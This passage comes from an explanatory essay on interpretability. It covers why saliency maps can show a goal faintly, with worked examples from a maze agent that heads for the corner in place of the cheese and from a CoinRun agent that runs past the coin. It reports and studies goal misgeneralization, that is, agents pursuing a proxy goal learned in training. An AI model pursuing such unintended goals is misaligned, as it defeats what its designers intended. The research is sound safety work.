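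Both results are consistent with low saliency on the cheese, because each saliency map covers only one state. In 60 percent of the 200 mazes, the most likely action stayed the same even when the activations in the 11 channels came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere. A map from one of these mazes could correctly show low saliency on the cheese for that decision, even though the policy depends on the cheese in other mazes.

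### Hiding the cheese from the later layers

Mini and colleagues came close to the comparison missing from Trim and Grayston's work, the same maze with and without cheese, by using what they call a cheese vector. They ran the network twice on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and took the difference between the two sets of activations at the halfway layer. They then subtracted this difference at every later step. If $h$ stands for the layer's 32,768 activations and $s$ for the mouse's current square, the modified activations are

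$$h'(s) = h_{\text{cheese}}(s) - \big[\,h_{\text{cheese}}(\text{start}) - h_{\text{no cheese}}(\text{start})\,\big]$$

When the mouse is at the starting square, two terms cancel, leaving exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. At every other square, the subtraction is only an approximation, because the bracketed expression stays the same as the mouse moves.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector substantially reduced the probability of the move towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes, the mouse then behaved as if the image contained no cheese, though Mini and colleagues show one maze where subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that the vector mostly encodes the cheese's location and little about the walls.

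Adding the cheese vector did not change the probability that the mouse went to the cheese. Perhaps the network's response to the cheese is already at its maximum, so a stronger signal makes no difference. Mini and colleagues also made a vector for the corner, by comparing a maze with an edited copy in which the reachable top right point was higher up. The asymmetry was reversed for this vector, since adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. So the corner and the cheese are not opposite ends of a single scale in the network.

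### Steering the mouse with one number

If channel 55 carries the cheese's position to the later layers, writing a false position into it should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel to +5.5, at the cell corresponding to a target square, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese, but targets far from the route between the bottom left and the top right were harder to reach.

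To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how readily the mouse takes the direct path to each square. For a path of $t$ steps, with action $a_i$ at square $s_i$, the score is the geometric mean of the action probabilities:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}$$

The root makes long and short paths comparable. If the mouse takes each correct step with probability 0.9, the score is 0.9 however long the path is.

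In mazes of 13×13 squares, the average score over all reachable squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised it to 0.695. These scores are not success rates. If each step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target only about 1 percent of the time. The heat maps show that the edits raise the scores above the unmodified network's, but they only partly control where the mouse goes.

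Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has further cheese-tracking circuits outside the 11 channels. This is likely, but some of the gap may arise because a single large value in one cell only crudely imitates what real cheese does to a channel.

The comparison with real cheese is also the paper's most direct evidence that the mouse's behavior depends on the cheese, because it doesn't require interpreting the channels. When cheese is added to a square and the walls stay the same, the mouse becomes more likely to take the path to that square.

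### When the mouse goes to the cheese

A mouse that responds to the cheese may still not pursue it, so a test of pursuit has to look at where the mouse ends up. Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top right five-by-five region, where it could have been during training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese about 71 percent of the time.

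They then asked whether the layout of a maze predicts the outcome. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$P(\text{reaches cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}$$

Here $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. All three weights were negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is larger. Mini and colleagues fitted the weights on 80 percent of the mazes and tested the predictions on the rest.

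| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess that the mouse reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, steps | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |

The regression makes a bit more than a third fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome. Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, instead of choosing between them at random.

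The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. This seems to be because the cheese has a stronger influence when it is close to where it was during training. If the mouse were instead comparing the two trips and picking the shorter one, the distance from the decision square to the corner should also help predict the outcome. On its own, that distance predicts the outcome no better than always making the same guess.

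The number of steps may matter partly because of how the experiment measures success. The mouse picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, so a longer route gives it more chances to go wrong. However, Mini and colleagues also show two mazes with the same straight-line distances, one of which has a longer route to the cheese. In that maze, the policy is far less likely to choose the cheese at the decision square.

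The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most interesting of the three. Suppose the cheese is 12 steps away in two mazes, but in a straight line it is about 3 squares away in the first, where the route bends round a wall, and about 10 squares away in the second. An agent that maximized its reward would treat the two mazes alike, because only the number of steps affects how soon the reward arrives. According to the regression, this mouse is more likely to go for the cheese in the first maze. Mini and colleagues describe its pursuit of the cheese as "perceptually activated", meaning that cheese that is closer in the image attracts the mouse more, even when the walk is just as long.

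The evidence for this is only suggestive. The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 of the 15 networks, with about 550 mazes each. The weight for the number of steps was negative in all 13, while the weight for the straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Mini and colleagues are also more cautious about the straight-line distance than about the number of steps.

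In the maze where Trim and Grayston found low saliency on the cheese, the cheese was at the bottom left, about as far from the top right corner as it could be. The regression predicts that the mouse is relatively unlikely to go for the cheese in a layout like that, so the low saliency may be a fair description of that one decision.

### Where the signal turns towards the corner

Activations halfway through the network track the cheese, yet the mouse sometimes walks to the corner. A later forum post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looks for the cause in the last convolutional layer. It starts with two mazes that differ by one piece of wall, so the mouse must go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Rotating them gives eight mazes. The activations of channel 121 add up to more than 35 in the two where the mouse must go up, and to less than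 11 in the other six.

The channel looks like a detector for "the cheese is up" only when the cheese is in the training region, the top right five-by-five area of the maze. The post reports on two sets of 1,000 mazes where the mouse is at a decision square and the channel's sum is above 30. In the set with the cheese inside the region, the mouse went up and the cheese lay that way 99.5 percent of the time. In the set with the cheese outside it, the mouse still went up in 95 percent of mazes, but the cheese lay that way in only 39 percent. In the other 61 percent, up was the way to the corner. Channel 73 does much the same for "right".

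"Go up" is therefore a better description of channel 121 than "the cheese is up". When the cheese is inside the training region, the two descriptions nearly always agree, so training did little to make the network separate them. The comparison is imperfect because decision squares tend to be closer to both targets when the cheese is inside the region, and the post acknowledges that it does not control for this.

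The post also sets channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The unmodified mouse found the cheese in 40 percent of the mazes, and the modified mouse in 52 percent. So the channel does push the mouse upwards, and in these mazes that makes it less likely to find the cheese. But going up rarely helps when the cheese is at the bottom, so weakening almost any "up" signal might have had a similar effect. The experiment doesn't show that removing this channel would fix the misgeneralization in general, and it could easily make the mouse worse at finding cheese in the top left.

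The 40 percent is far below the average of 71 percent, and according to the post, success is extremely low in 25×25 mazes with the cheese in that corner. The agent therefore pursues the cheese reliably in some layouts and rarely in others.

The post suggests that many components push the mouse, some towards the cheese and others towards the corner, and that it goes in the direction with the stronger total. The post's explanation for the corner components, which it calls a wild guess, is that the mouse learned to go to the corner early in training and to the cheese later, and that training stopped once it reached the cheese every time, before the older habit had disappeared.

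*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* makes this guess more plausible, because it suggests that an early goal can survive later training. In its experiments, maze agents are trained to reach one object and then, in many cases, a different one. Each agent is then tested on pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and its preference is the share of mazes in which it reaches one object before the other. Agents still preferred the shape or colour of the first object after the second stage of training, even when the second object did not share it. However, the rewarded object changed partway through those experiments, whereas the mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese throughout, and nobody has traced the corner habit through the mouse's own training.

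If the post's account is right, it also explains how a saliency map could be faint at the cheese and still be accurate. When the cheese is far from the training region, channels such as 121 may respond mainly to the route to the corner. The cheese pixels would then have little influence on the logit of "up", so a map of that logit would be faint at the cheese. If the cheese were closer to the corner, a map of the same network could be bright there.

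## Why can a policy depend on a goal that has low saliency?

A goal can have low saliency in a frame even when removing it would change the agent's choice. Low saliency is sometimes accurate, because the goal may have little influence on that particular move. When it is misleading, the cause can be the mathematics of gradients or the way researchers scale, add up and average the maps. Each cause can be tested for, in most cases by changing something in the image and running the network again.

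### Saturation

A network may contain a cheese detector that reaches its maximum at a faint trace of cheese and then stays there. As an illustration, let $x$ be the amount of cheese colour at a square, from 0 for bare floor to 1, and let the detector be

$$h = \min(1, 10x)$$

A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Networks can easily build such a detector from ReLUs, since $h$ equals $\text{ReLU}(10x) - \text{ReLU}(10x - 1)$.

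Suppose that "left" and "right" are the only actions, that the logit of "left" minus the logit of "right" is $4h - 2$, and that the cheese gives $x = 0.8$. Then $h$ is 1, the difference is 2, and the probability of "left" is 0.88. Painting floor over the cheese lowers $h$ to 0, which changes the difference to −2 and the probability to 0.12, so the cheese determines which move is more likely. But the gradient at $x = 0.8$ is zero, because $h$ stays at 1 if $x$ moves to 0.79 or 0.81, and the cheese is therefore black on a gradient map.

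Sundararajan and colleagues make the same argument with $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. The output changes by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, yet the gradient at 2 is zero. They propose a requirement called sensitivity, which plain gradients violate: if an image differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

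Integrated gradients satisfy it, because they add up the gradients on the way from the baseline to the image. In the illustration, with a baseline of $x = 0$, the gradient of the logit difference is 40 until $x$ reaches 0.1, which is the first eighth of the path, and zero from there on. The score is therefore

$$0.8 \times \left( 40 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \right) = 4$$

This is the whole change from −2 to 2. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), gives the same number without following a path. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes credit back in proportion to the differences. Here $h$ changes by 1 while $x$ changes by 0.8, a ratio of 1.25, and each unit of $h$ adds 4 to the output, so the score is $0.8 \times 1.25 \times 4 = 4$.

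Both results depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a blurred image that still has $x = 0.5$ at the square, $h$ is 1 at both ends and the cheese scores 0. If the baseline has $x = 0.05$, the cheese scores 2. Each score is the correct difference between the outputs for two images, but only the baseline with bare floor corresponds to removing the cheese. The number of points on the path also matters. Five evenly spaced points fall at 0.16, 0.32, 0.48, 0.64 and 0.80, where $h$ is flat, and give a total of 0. Twenty points give 3.2, because two of them fall where $h$ is steep. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with the actual difference between the outputs, and adding points until the two roughly agree.

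Real networks do saturate. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) tracked the logit along the path from a blank image to a photograph, for 2,500 photographs and three image classifiers. On average, 90 percent of the change in the logit had happened by 28, 38 and 49 percent of the way along the path in the three classifiers. A plain gradient map takes its derivatives at the photograph itself, which usually lies well inside the part of the path where the logit barely changes.

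However, the gradients in the flat stretch were not zero. This stretch accounts for only a tenth of the change in the logit, but Miglani and colleagues found that its scores, ignoring sign, were 1.8 to 2.5 times as large as those of the steep stretch. They were also noisier and ranked the pixels less faithfully. So in a real network, saturation may hide an object in noise instead of making it black on the map. Saturation can also make a map of integrated gradients noisy, but the scores for the cheese still add up to the correct total if the baseline differs from the image only in the cheese.

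Saturation is more common in some tasks than in others. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient multiplied by the input, and concluded that saturation is probably uncommon there. In language models, saturation occurs in the attention layers, where a softmax sets how much each word's representation depends on the other words. *AtP* (2024) reports that many components in these layers have a large true effect but rank low by gradient, and it reduces the problem by recomputing the softmax exactly.

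One could test for saturation in the maze agent by fading the cheese into the floor in ten or twenty steps and plotting the logit difference at each step. If the curve is flat near the real image and drops steeply just before the cheese disappears, the gradient map was taken on the flat part. Trim and Grayston could have done this with the maze where the cheese was faint. Their map alone can't show whether the agent has a saturated cheese detector or none at all.

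### Confident actions

The softmax can also make the gradient small. With two actions, the gradient of an action's probability $p$ is scaled by $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is close to 1. Suppose the logit difference is 4.6 and the cheese adds 6 to it. The probability is then 0.99 and hardly responds to a small change in the cheese, so the cheese has low saliency. Without the cheese, the logit difference would be −1.4 and the probability would be 0.20.

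When a model is confident, the gradient of its predicted probability vanishes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) describes this problem for Grad-CAM, which computes a coarser map from a late layer of an image classifier. *GAUGE* (2026), which scores the parts of inputs that combine images with text or tables, avoids the problem by using the logit of the predicted class. It shows that the logarithm of the probability is no better than the probability itself, because its gradient also vanishes.

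Because the factor $p(1-p)$ cancels when a map is scaled to its brightest pixel, confidence can't make the cheese faint *relative to the mouse* if there are only two actions. With three or more actions, it can change the relative brightness within a frame. For illustration, let "right" have a probability of 0.79, "down" 0.20 and "left" 0.01. One pixel near the mouse raises the logit of "down" with a derivative of 1, and one cheese pixel raises the logit of "left" with a derivative of 1. The derivatives of the probability of "right" are then

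$$-0.79 \times 0.20 = -0.158 \quad \text{and} \quad -0.79 \times 0.01 = -0.0079$$

The cheese pixel is a twentieth as bright as the other pixel only because "left" is currently unlikely. But if moving the cheese next to the mouse added 5 to the logit of "left", the probability of "left" would rise from 1 percent to 60 percent.

In Trim and Grayston's maze with the faint cheese, the network gave "right" a probability of 69 percent. This makes $p(1-p)$ about 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25, so overconfidence does not explain that map well. The cheese could still be faint because it mainly affects a move that had a low probability.

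A researcher can check for this by computing the map for the difference between the logits of the two competing moves and reporting the action probabilities with it. Using a single logit also avoids the flat softmax, but *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) points out that a logit's gradient can change without any change in the probabilities.

### Two cues for the same move

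If two cues in the image support the same move, one of them may be enough for the network to choose it. Suppose the cheese is in the top right of the maze, as in training, so the cheese and the route to the corner both support "up". In an illustrative network, the corner cue has strength $x_1 = 0.9$, the cheese cue has strength $x_2 = 0.8$, and the logit of "up" minus the logit of the only other action is $4\max(x_1, x_2) - 2$.

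| Cue removed | Logit difference | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Cheese | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Corner | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Both | −2.0 | 0.12 |

The cheese has a gradient of zero because it is the weaker cue. Removing it has no effect, and removing the corner cue has only a small one, but removing both reverses the policy's choice. An experimenter who removed only the cheese in this maze would conclude that the policy doesn't depend on it. That would be true in this state but false in a state without the corner cue, so the definition of dependence has to cover more than one state.

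Integrated gradients don't solve this problem, because the corner cue is stronger at every point on the straight path from zero and so gets all the credit. The Shapley-Shubik method averages over the orders in which the cues can appear, so it would give 0.5 to the corner and 0.4 to the cheese, out of a total of 0.9.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe an even worse case, a network that outputs the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, each has a gradient of zero, and removing either one doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero do work here, and give each input half the credit.

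A similar problem occurs when the network needs both cues and the output follows the weaker one, as in $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The stronger cue then has a gradient of zero, even though the output would fall to zero without it. Shrikumar and colleagues found this problem in a network trained on simulated 200-letter DNA sequences to recognize, among other things, whether two short patterns were both present. Integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and a simple version of DeepLIFT all occasionally missed one of the patterns, although the correct answer depended on both.

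*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* found 11 channels that track the cheese. This redundancy *inside* the network doesn't make the cheese fainter on a pixel map, because the derivative of the output with respect to a cheese pixel adds up the effects through all the channels. But someone who switches off only one channel may see little change and wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't use the cheese.

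Detecting redundant cues requires testing the policy with both cues, with each cue alone, and with neither. In a maze, this could mean removing the cheese, walling off the route to the corner, and doing both, then comparing each result with the unmodified maze. If removing both cues has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, the policy can use either cue when the other is missing.

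### A small change of colour and a large change of place

A gradient measures the effect of a slight change in colour. It can predict the effect of a large change, such as the cheese disappearing or moving, only if the output keeps changing at the same rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone fades the cheese into the floor. Let $t$ be 0 for the real cheese and 1 for bare floor, and let the logit difference be

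$$F(t) = 2 - 0.1t - 3.9t^2$$

The gradient at $t = 0$ is −0.1, which predicts that removing the cheese lowers the difference from 2 to 1.9. It actually falls to −2. For a tenth of the change, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.01 and the actual drop is 0.049. The error is 3.9 in one case and 0.039 in the other, so a change ten times as large has an error a hundred times as large. *GAUGE* proves a general version. If $d$ is the change and $H$ is the largest curvature on the way, the error of the gradient estimate is at most

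$$\frac{H}{2} \lVert d \rVert^2$$

In the illustration $H$ is 7.8 and $d$ is 1, so the bound is 3.9 and the error reaches it.

The effect of moving the cheese is even harder to predict from saliency in the goal region, because the move also changes pixels elsewhere. The old square turns from yellow to brown, and the new square turns from brown to yellow. The gradients that matter for the second change are on the new square, which is currently empty floor, so a researcher who looks only at the saliency of the cheese misses them.

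Language-model researchers have studied the size of such errors, because they use the gradient to estimate what would happen if they replaced one of a model's internal activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, after the activation in question. The curvature of the neuron itself had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature that mattered, and a correction based on it was worse than none. They propose a reliability score, the error expected from curvature divided by the size of the gradient estimate:

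$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the starting point, and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the gradient estimate. When the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. In the illustration, the score is $7.8 / (2 \times 0.1) = 39$, which strongly suggests that the estimate is unreliable.

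The score would be of little help with the maze network. The network's convolutions, max-pooling and ReLUs make each logit piecewise linear, so every second derivative is zero within a piece. The error comes from crossing between pieces, so the score at the starting point is zero however large the error is. Zhang and Wang's theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes a smooth function, and *GAUGE* likewise notes that its bound may not hold once a change crosses a ReLU boundary. Taking gradients at several points along the path of the change, as integrated gradients do, works better for such a network.

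*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) combines gradient estimates with exact measurements from a few real replacements. In its test on the language model GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the estimation error, so measuring a handful exactly can remove most of it. Estimates are attractive for a language model because it may have thousands of components to measure. But a maze has only one piece of cheese, so there is no good reason to use a gradient estimate when measuring the effect of removing the cheese takes one extra run of the network.

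### Small objects

One square of a 25×25 maze is 0.16 percent of the image. Suppose, as an illustration, that the average cheese pixel scores 20 times as high as the average pixel elsewhere. The cheese's share of all the saliency in the image is still only

$$\frac{20 \times 0.0016}{20 \times 0.0016 + 0.9984} \approx 3.1\%$$

The same saliency map can give opposite impressions depending on how the result is reported. Saying that the agent gives 3 percent of its attention to the cheese would suggest that it ignores the cheese. Saying that this is about 19 times the cheese's share of the area gives the opposite impression.

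Scaling each map to its brightest pixel can also hide a goal whose colour values each have a small effect but together change the agent's choice. Suppose the brightest pixel, on the mouse, has a derivative of 4, and each of the cheese's colour values has a derivative of 0.2. The cheese then appears at 5 percent of full brightness. But removing it changes about 21 values at once, three for each of its seven or so pixels. If each value changes by 0.5 and all the effects are in the same direction, the logit difference changes by about $21 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 2.1$, enough to lower the probability of "left" from 0.88 to 0.48.

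Greydanus and colleagues blur part of the image, which changes many pixels together, but the blur needs to fit the object. Theirs is a soft disc with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, which is about two maze squares on the 64×64 image. If it were centred on the cheese, it would also blur the walls around it, so one couldn't tell whether the cheese or the walls had caused a high score.

Researchers can test whether a policy depends on a small goal by replacing exactly the goal's pixels with floor, then doing the same to other objects of the same size for comparison. If only a saliency map is available, the goal's saliency per pixel is a better guide than its total saliency.

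### Rare decisions

A mouse in a corridor can go forwards or back, and it hardly needs the cheese to choose between them until it reaches a decision square. Suppose a route has 40 steps and 3 of them are at forks. For illustration, let the cheese have 30 percent of the saliency at the forks and 1 percent everywhere else. The average over the route is

$$\frac{3 \times 30\% + 37 \times 1\%}{40} \approx 3.2\%$$

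Judging by the average, the agent seems to barely respond to the cheese, but the cheese has a large influence whenever there is a choice to make. Looking at individual frames doesn't necessarily help, because someone who picks five of the 40 frames at random has about a two in three chance of missing all three forks.

Greydanus and colleagues found sudden changes of this kind in Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The researchers expected the tunnel's location to be salient from early in the game, but the agent switched into what they call a tunneling mode within a single frame. In one example, the critic's map showed little activity, but 20 frames later it was bright at the far left of the wall and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. A researcher who had looked only at the earlier frame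 could have concluded that this part of the wall didn't matter to the agent.

To check for rare decisions, one can separate the frames where they occur from the rest before averaging saliency. This is easy in mazes, because a program can find the decision squares from the layout. In other games, one could remove the goal from each frame in turn and select the frames where this changes the most likely action. Separating the frames would also make Beylier and colleagues' averages more informative about goals.

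### Effects that cancel

Some methods keep the sign of each score when adding the scores up, so large effects in opposite directions can produce a total near zero. Suppose replacing the cheese with floor changes both the red and blue values, and the red change adds 1.5 to the logit difference while the blue change subtracts 1.4. The signed total is 0.1, but the absolute values add up to 2.9. *GAUGE* adds absolute values to avoid this cancellation.

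Neither total is always the right one to use. If the gradients predict the change well, turning the cheese into floor changes the logit difference by only 0.1, and the larger total exaggerates the effect of removing the cheese. But the larger total does reflect the network's strong response to the cheese's colour, and cheese of a slightly different yellow might change the agent's move. The standard gradient map avoids this particular problem by keeping the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels.

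Averaging over mazes is a more serious source of cancellation. Suppose an agent follows the cheese, so the cheese adds 2 to the logit of "left" in mazes where it lies to the left and subtracts 2 in mazes where it lies to the right. With equal numbers of both, the cheese's average effect on that logit is zero, the same as for an agent that ignores the cheese.

Reporting both signed and absolute totals helps, because a large gap between them shows that positive and negative values have cancelled. When averaging over mazes, it also helps to replace "left" with "the move towards the cheese", so that an agent that follows the cheese gets a positive score in every maze.

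### The wrong output

A saliency map of the value function can show the goal only faintly even when the policy depends on it. For example, a mouse might be at a fork with cheese ten steps to the left. If reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and each step of delay reduces the value by 1 percent, the correct value estimate is $10 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 9.0$. If the cheese is ten steps to the right instead, the estimate is still 9.0, but the policy's probability of going left might fall from 0.9 to 0.1. In mazes where the cheese is always near the top right corner, the value function could even learn to estimate value from the mouse's distance to the corner, without responding to the cheese.

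In Space Invaders, where the agent shoots at rows of aliens, Greydanus and colleagues saw the actor and the critic respond to the same target at different times. When the agent began to aim at an alien, that alien was bright on the actor's map, but the critic's map was still bright at an alien the agent had just destroyed. The new target became bright on the critic's map only when the shot was about to earn a reward. Someone who had only the critic's map would have found the target faint while the agent was aiming at it.

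Here the check is simply to make both maps, and to use the actor's for claims about what the agent does.

### What the agent remembers

Some agents have a recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame. Their policy may depend on where an object was a moment ago, and a map of the current frame can't show this. As an illustration, let the memory $m$ be a running average of an object's visibility $x$:

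$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t$$

After the object has been in view for a long time, $m$ is 1. With a logit difference of $4m - 2$, the probability of the corresponding action is 0.88. Erasing the object from the current frame lowers $m$ to 0.9 and the probability to 0.83. Erasing it from seven frames in a row lowers the probability to 0.48, and erasing it from every frame lowers it to 0.12. The saliency map of one frame measures only the drop from 0.88 to 0.83.

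This makes a well-known result from Pong harder to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that won over 95 percent of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached the agent's paddle, saliency was high at the paddle and low almost everywhere else, including at the ball. Once the agent had hit the winning shot, saliency centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that saliency on the ball was low at first because the ball and the opponent move in a fully predictable way. They conclude that the agent has learned a precise sequence of actions that works against this one opponent.

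The agent may have memorized a sequence of moves, but it also has a memory of earlier frames, and a few of those are enough to work out where a ball is heading. If the memory already contains the ball's path, blurring the ball in one frame would make little difference even to an agent that follows the ball closely. Moving the ball onto a new course in mid-flight and keeping it there would help to separate the two explanations. An agent that follows the ball should adjust its paddle after a few frames, whereas one that has memorized a sequence should carry on and miss.

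Greydanus and colleagues first tested memory by shrinking its values by 1 percent and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball touched the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the policy may be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

Recurrent networks often use activation functions that level off at both ends, and this saturation can make gradient maps less reliable. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) found that saturation distorted gradient maps in small recurrent networks of known design, and that it affected integrated gradients much less than the gradient multiplied by the input.

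Erasing or moving the object in several consecutive frames, or from the start of the episode, tests whether memory explains the low saliency. Memory cannot be the cause for the maze agent, because its network receives only the current frame.

### A location has no pixels of its own

Langosco and colleagues describe the maze agent's training as ambiguous between a visual feature, the cheese, and a positional one, the top right. The difference matters for saliency maps because someone can brighten or erase the cheese's pixels, but no such edit removes the top right from an image. The pixels there show ordinary floor or wall, and what makes that spot the top right is its position relative to everything else.

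A policy that heads for the top right corner needs information about where the mouse is, where the walls are and which way is up, and the relevant pixels may be anywhere along the route. The network may also use the border of the maze to orient itself. Trim and Grayston found that the outer edges and corners form their own groups in the first layer's activations, with a different group for each edge, though they note that this may be a by-product of how convolutions work. If the policy chooses its next step based on the walls around the mouse, the floor in the corner can have a gradient of zero and appear dark on the saliency map, even though the corner is the agent's goal.

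The reverse is possible as well. Consider an illustrative agent that has a fixed preference for "right" and otherwise responds only to cheese. Its logit difference between "right" and "left" is

$$1.3 + 5\,c_{\text{corner}} - 0.5\,c_{\text{bottom left}}$$

where each $c$ is the amount of cheese colour at that place. It responds ten times as strongly to cheese in the corner, because that is where the cheese was in training. Now put the cheese at the bottom left. The difference is 0.8 and the probability of "right" is 69 percent. The gradient is 5 at the empty corner and −0.5 at the cheese, so the map is bright in the top right and faint at the cheese.

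Trim and Grayston found this pattern, and I chose my example's numbers to match their 69 percent. The agent in the example does not respond to the corner as a place.

An agent that doesn't seek the corner can still produce a bright area in the top right of the saliency map if it prefers "right" and responds strongly to cheese in the corner. A corner-seeking agent could produce the same map if its route depended on the walls near the corner. The brightness of the top right, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether the corner is a goal.

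Telling these agents apart requires changing either the object or the position while keeping the other fixed. Painting a patch of cheese colour in the corner should make the agent in the example go right with a probability of 99.7 percent. To test for the influence of a location, one can change the walls, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* edits a maze in roughly this way to make its corner vector. Smaller mazes offer another test. Padding fills the rest of the image, so the top right of the maze can be in a different place from the top right of the image. If the image contains no cheese and the mouse follows the corner of the maze when that corner moves, the location itself is influencing the policy.

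## Did an agent trained to collect coins really ignore the coin?

The agent did mostly ignore the coin. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past pits, monsters and buzzsaws, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) then moved it to random places in new levels. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

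That paper is an early version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues that describes the maze with the cheese in the corner. The 2022 version adds saliency maps of the CoinRun agent, which highlight the end wall at least as much as the coin. These maps fit the agent's behaviour fairly well. The maze agent's map fits less well, because it highlights the cheese only faintly even though the agent usually gets it. But the CoinRun maps are of the value function, which does not choose actions, so the best evidence about the coin comes from tests that changed the game.

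### Collecting coins by accident

An agent that only runs right will bump into many coins on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin was placed at random. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. Interpreting that number requires knowing how often an agent that ignores the coin would collect it.

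Langosco and colleagues estimated how often the agent would collect the coin by accident. They made the coin invisible, so the agent couldn't aim for it. This baseline can leave everything else unchanged, including the level layouts and the agent's skill at jumping and dodging.

Even the agent that had only ever seen the coin at the right end missed it less often than the invisible-coin baseline, so it may not ignore the coin completely. If visibility is the only difference between the two conditions, seeing the coin changes what the agent does in some levels. This small dependence on the coin is far from pursuing it. For example, the coin might make the agent jump slightly earlier or later, which would sometimes be enough to touch it.

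Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline, a scripted agent that switches randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. It collected the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. With 50,000 levels for each agent, that gap would be more than 11 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the scripted agent also dies more often, which could explain the gap even if neither agent responds to the coin. For example, if the coin lies in the path of an agent running right in 65 percent of levels, an agent that survives to reach it in 85 percent of those levels collects it in 55 percent of all levels, and one that survives in 91 percent collects it in 59 percent.

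Armstrong and colleagues also think better survival plausibly explains the gap, and they looked at individual levels to check. In one, the agent jumps up and down against the right wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. Nothing prevents it from turning round, so this is better evidence that the agent isn't after the coin than the percentages are.

They also tested an agent that goes for the coin, trained with their proprietary algorithm, ACE. From unlabelled images of the new levels, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. Choosing between them takes only one bit of human feedback. The agent then trained further on the coin reward. It collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, and it turned back for the coin in the level where the ordinary agent stayed at the wall. The ordinary agent's score is only a little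 over a fifth of the way from the scripted baseline's score to the ACE agent's.

The ordinary agent's failure does not mean that its network was unable to learn about coins. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes that doing this in 2 percent of levels was enough to prevent the misgeneralization.

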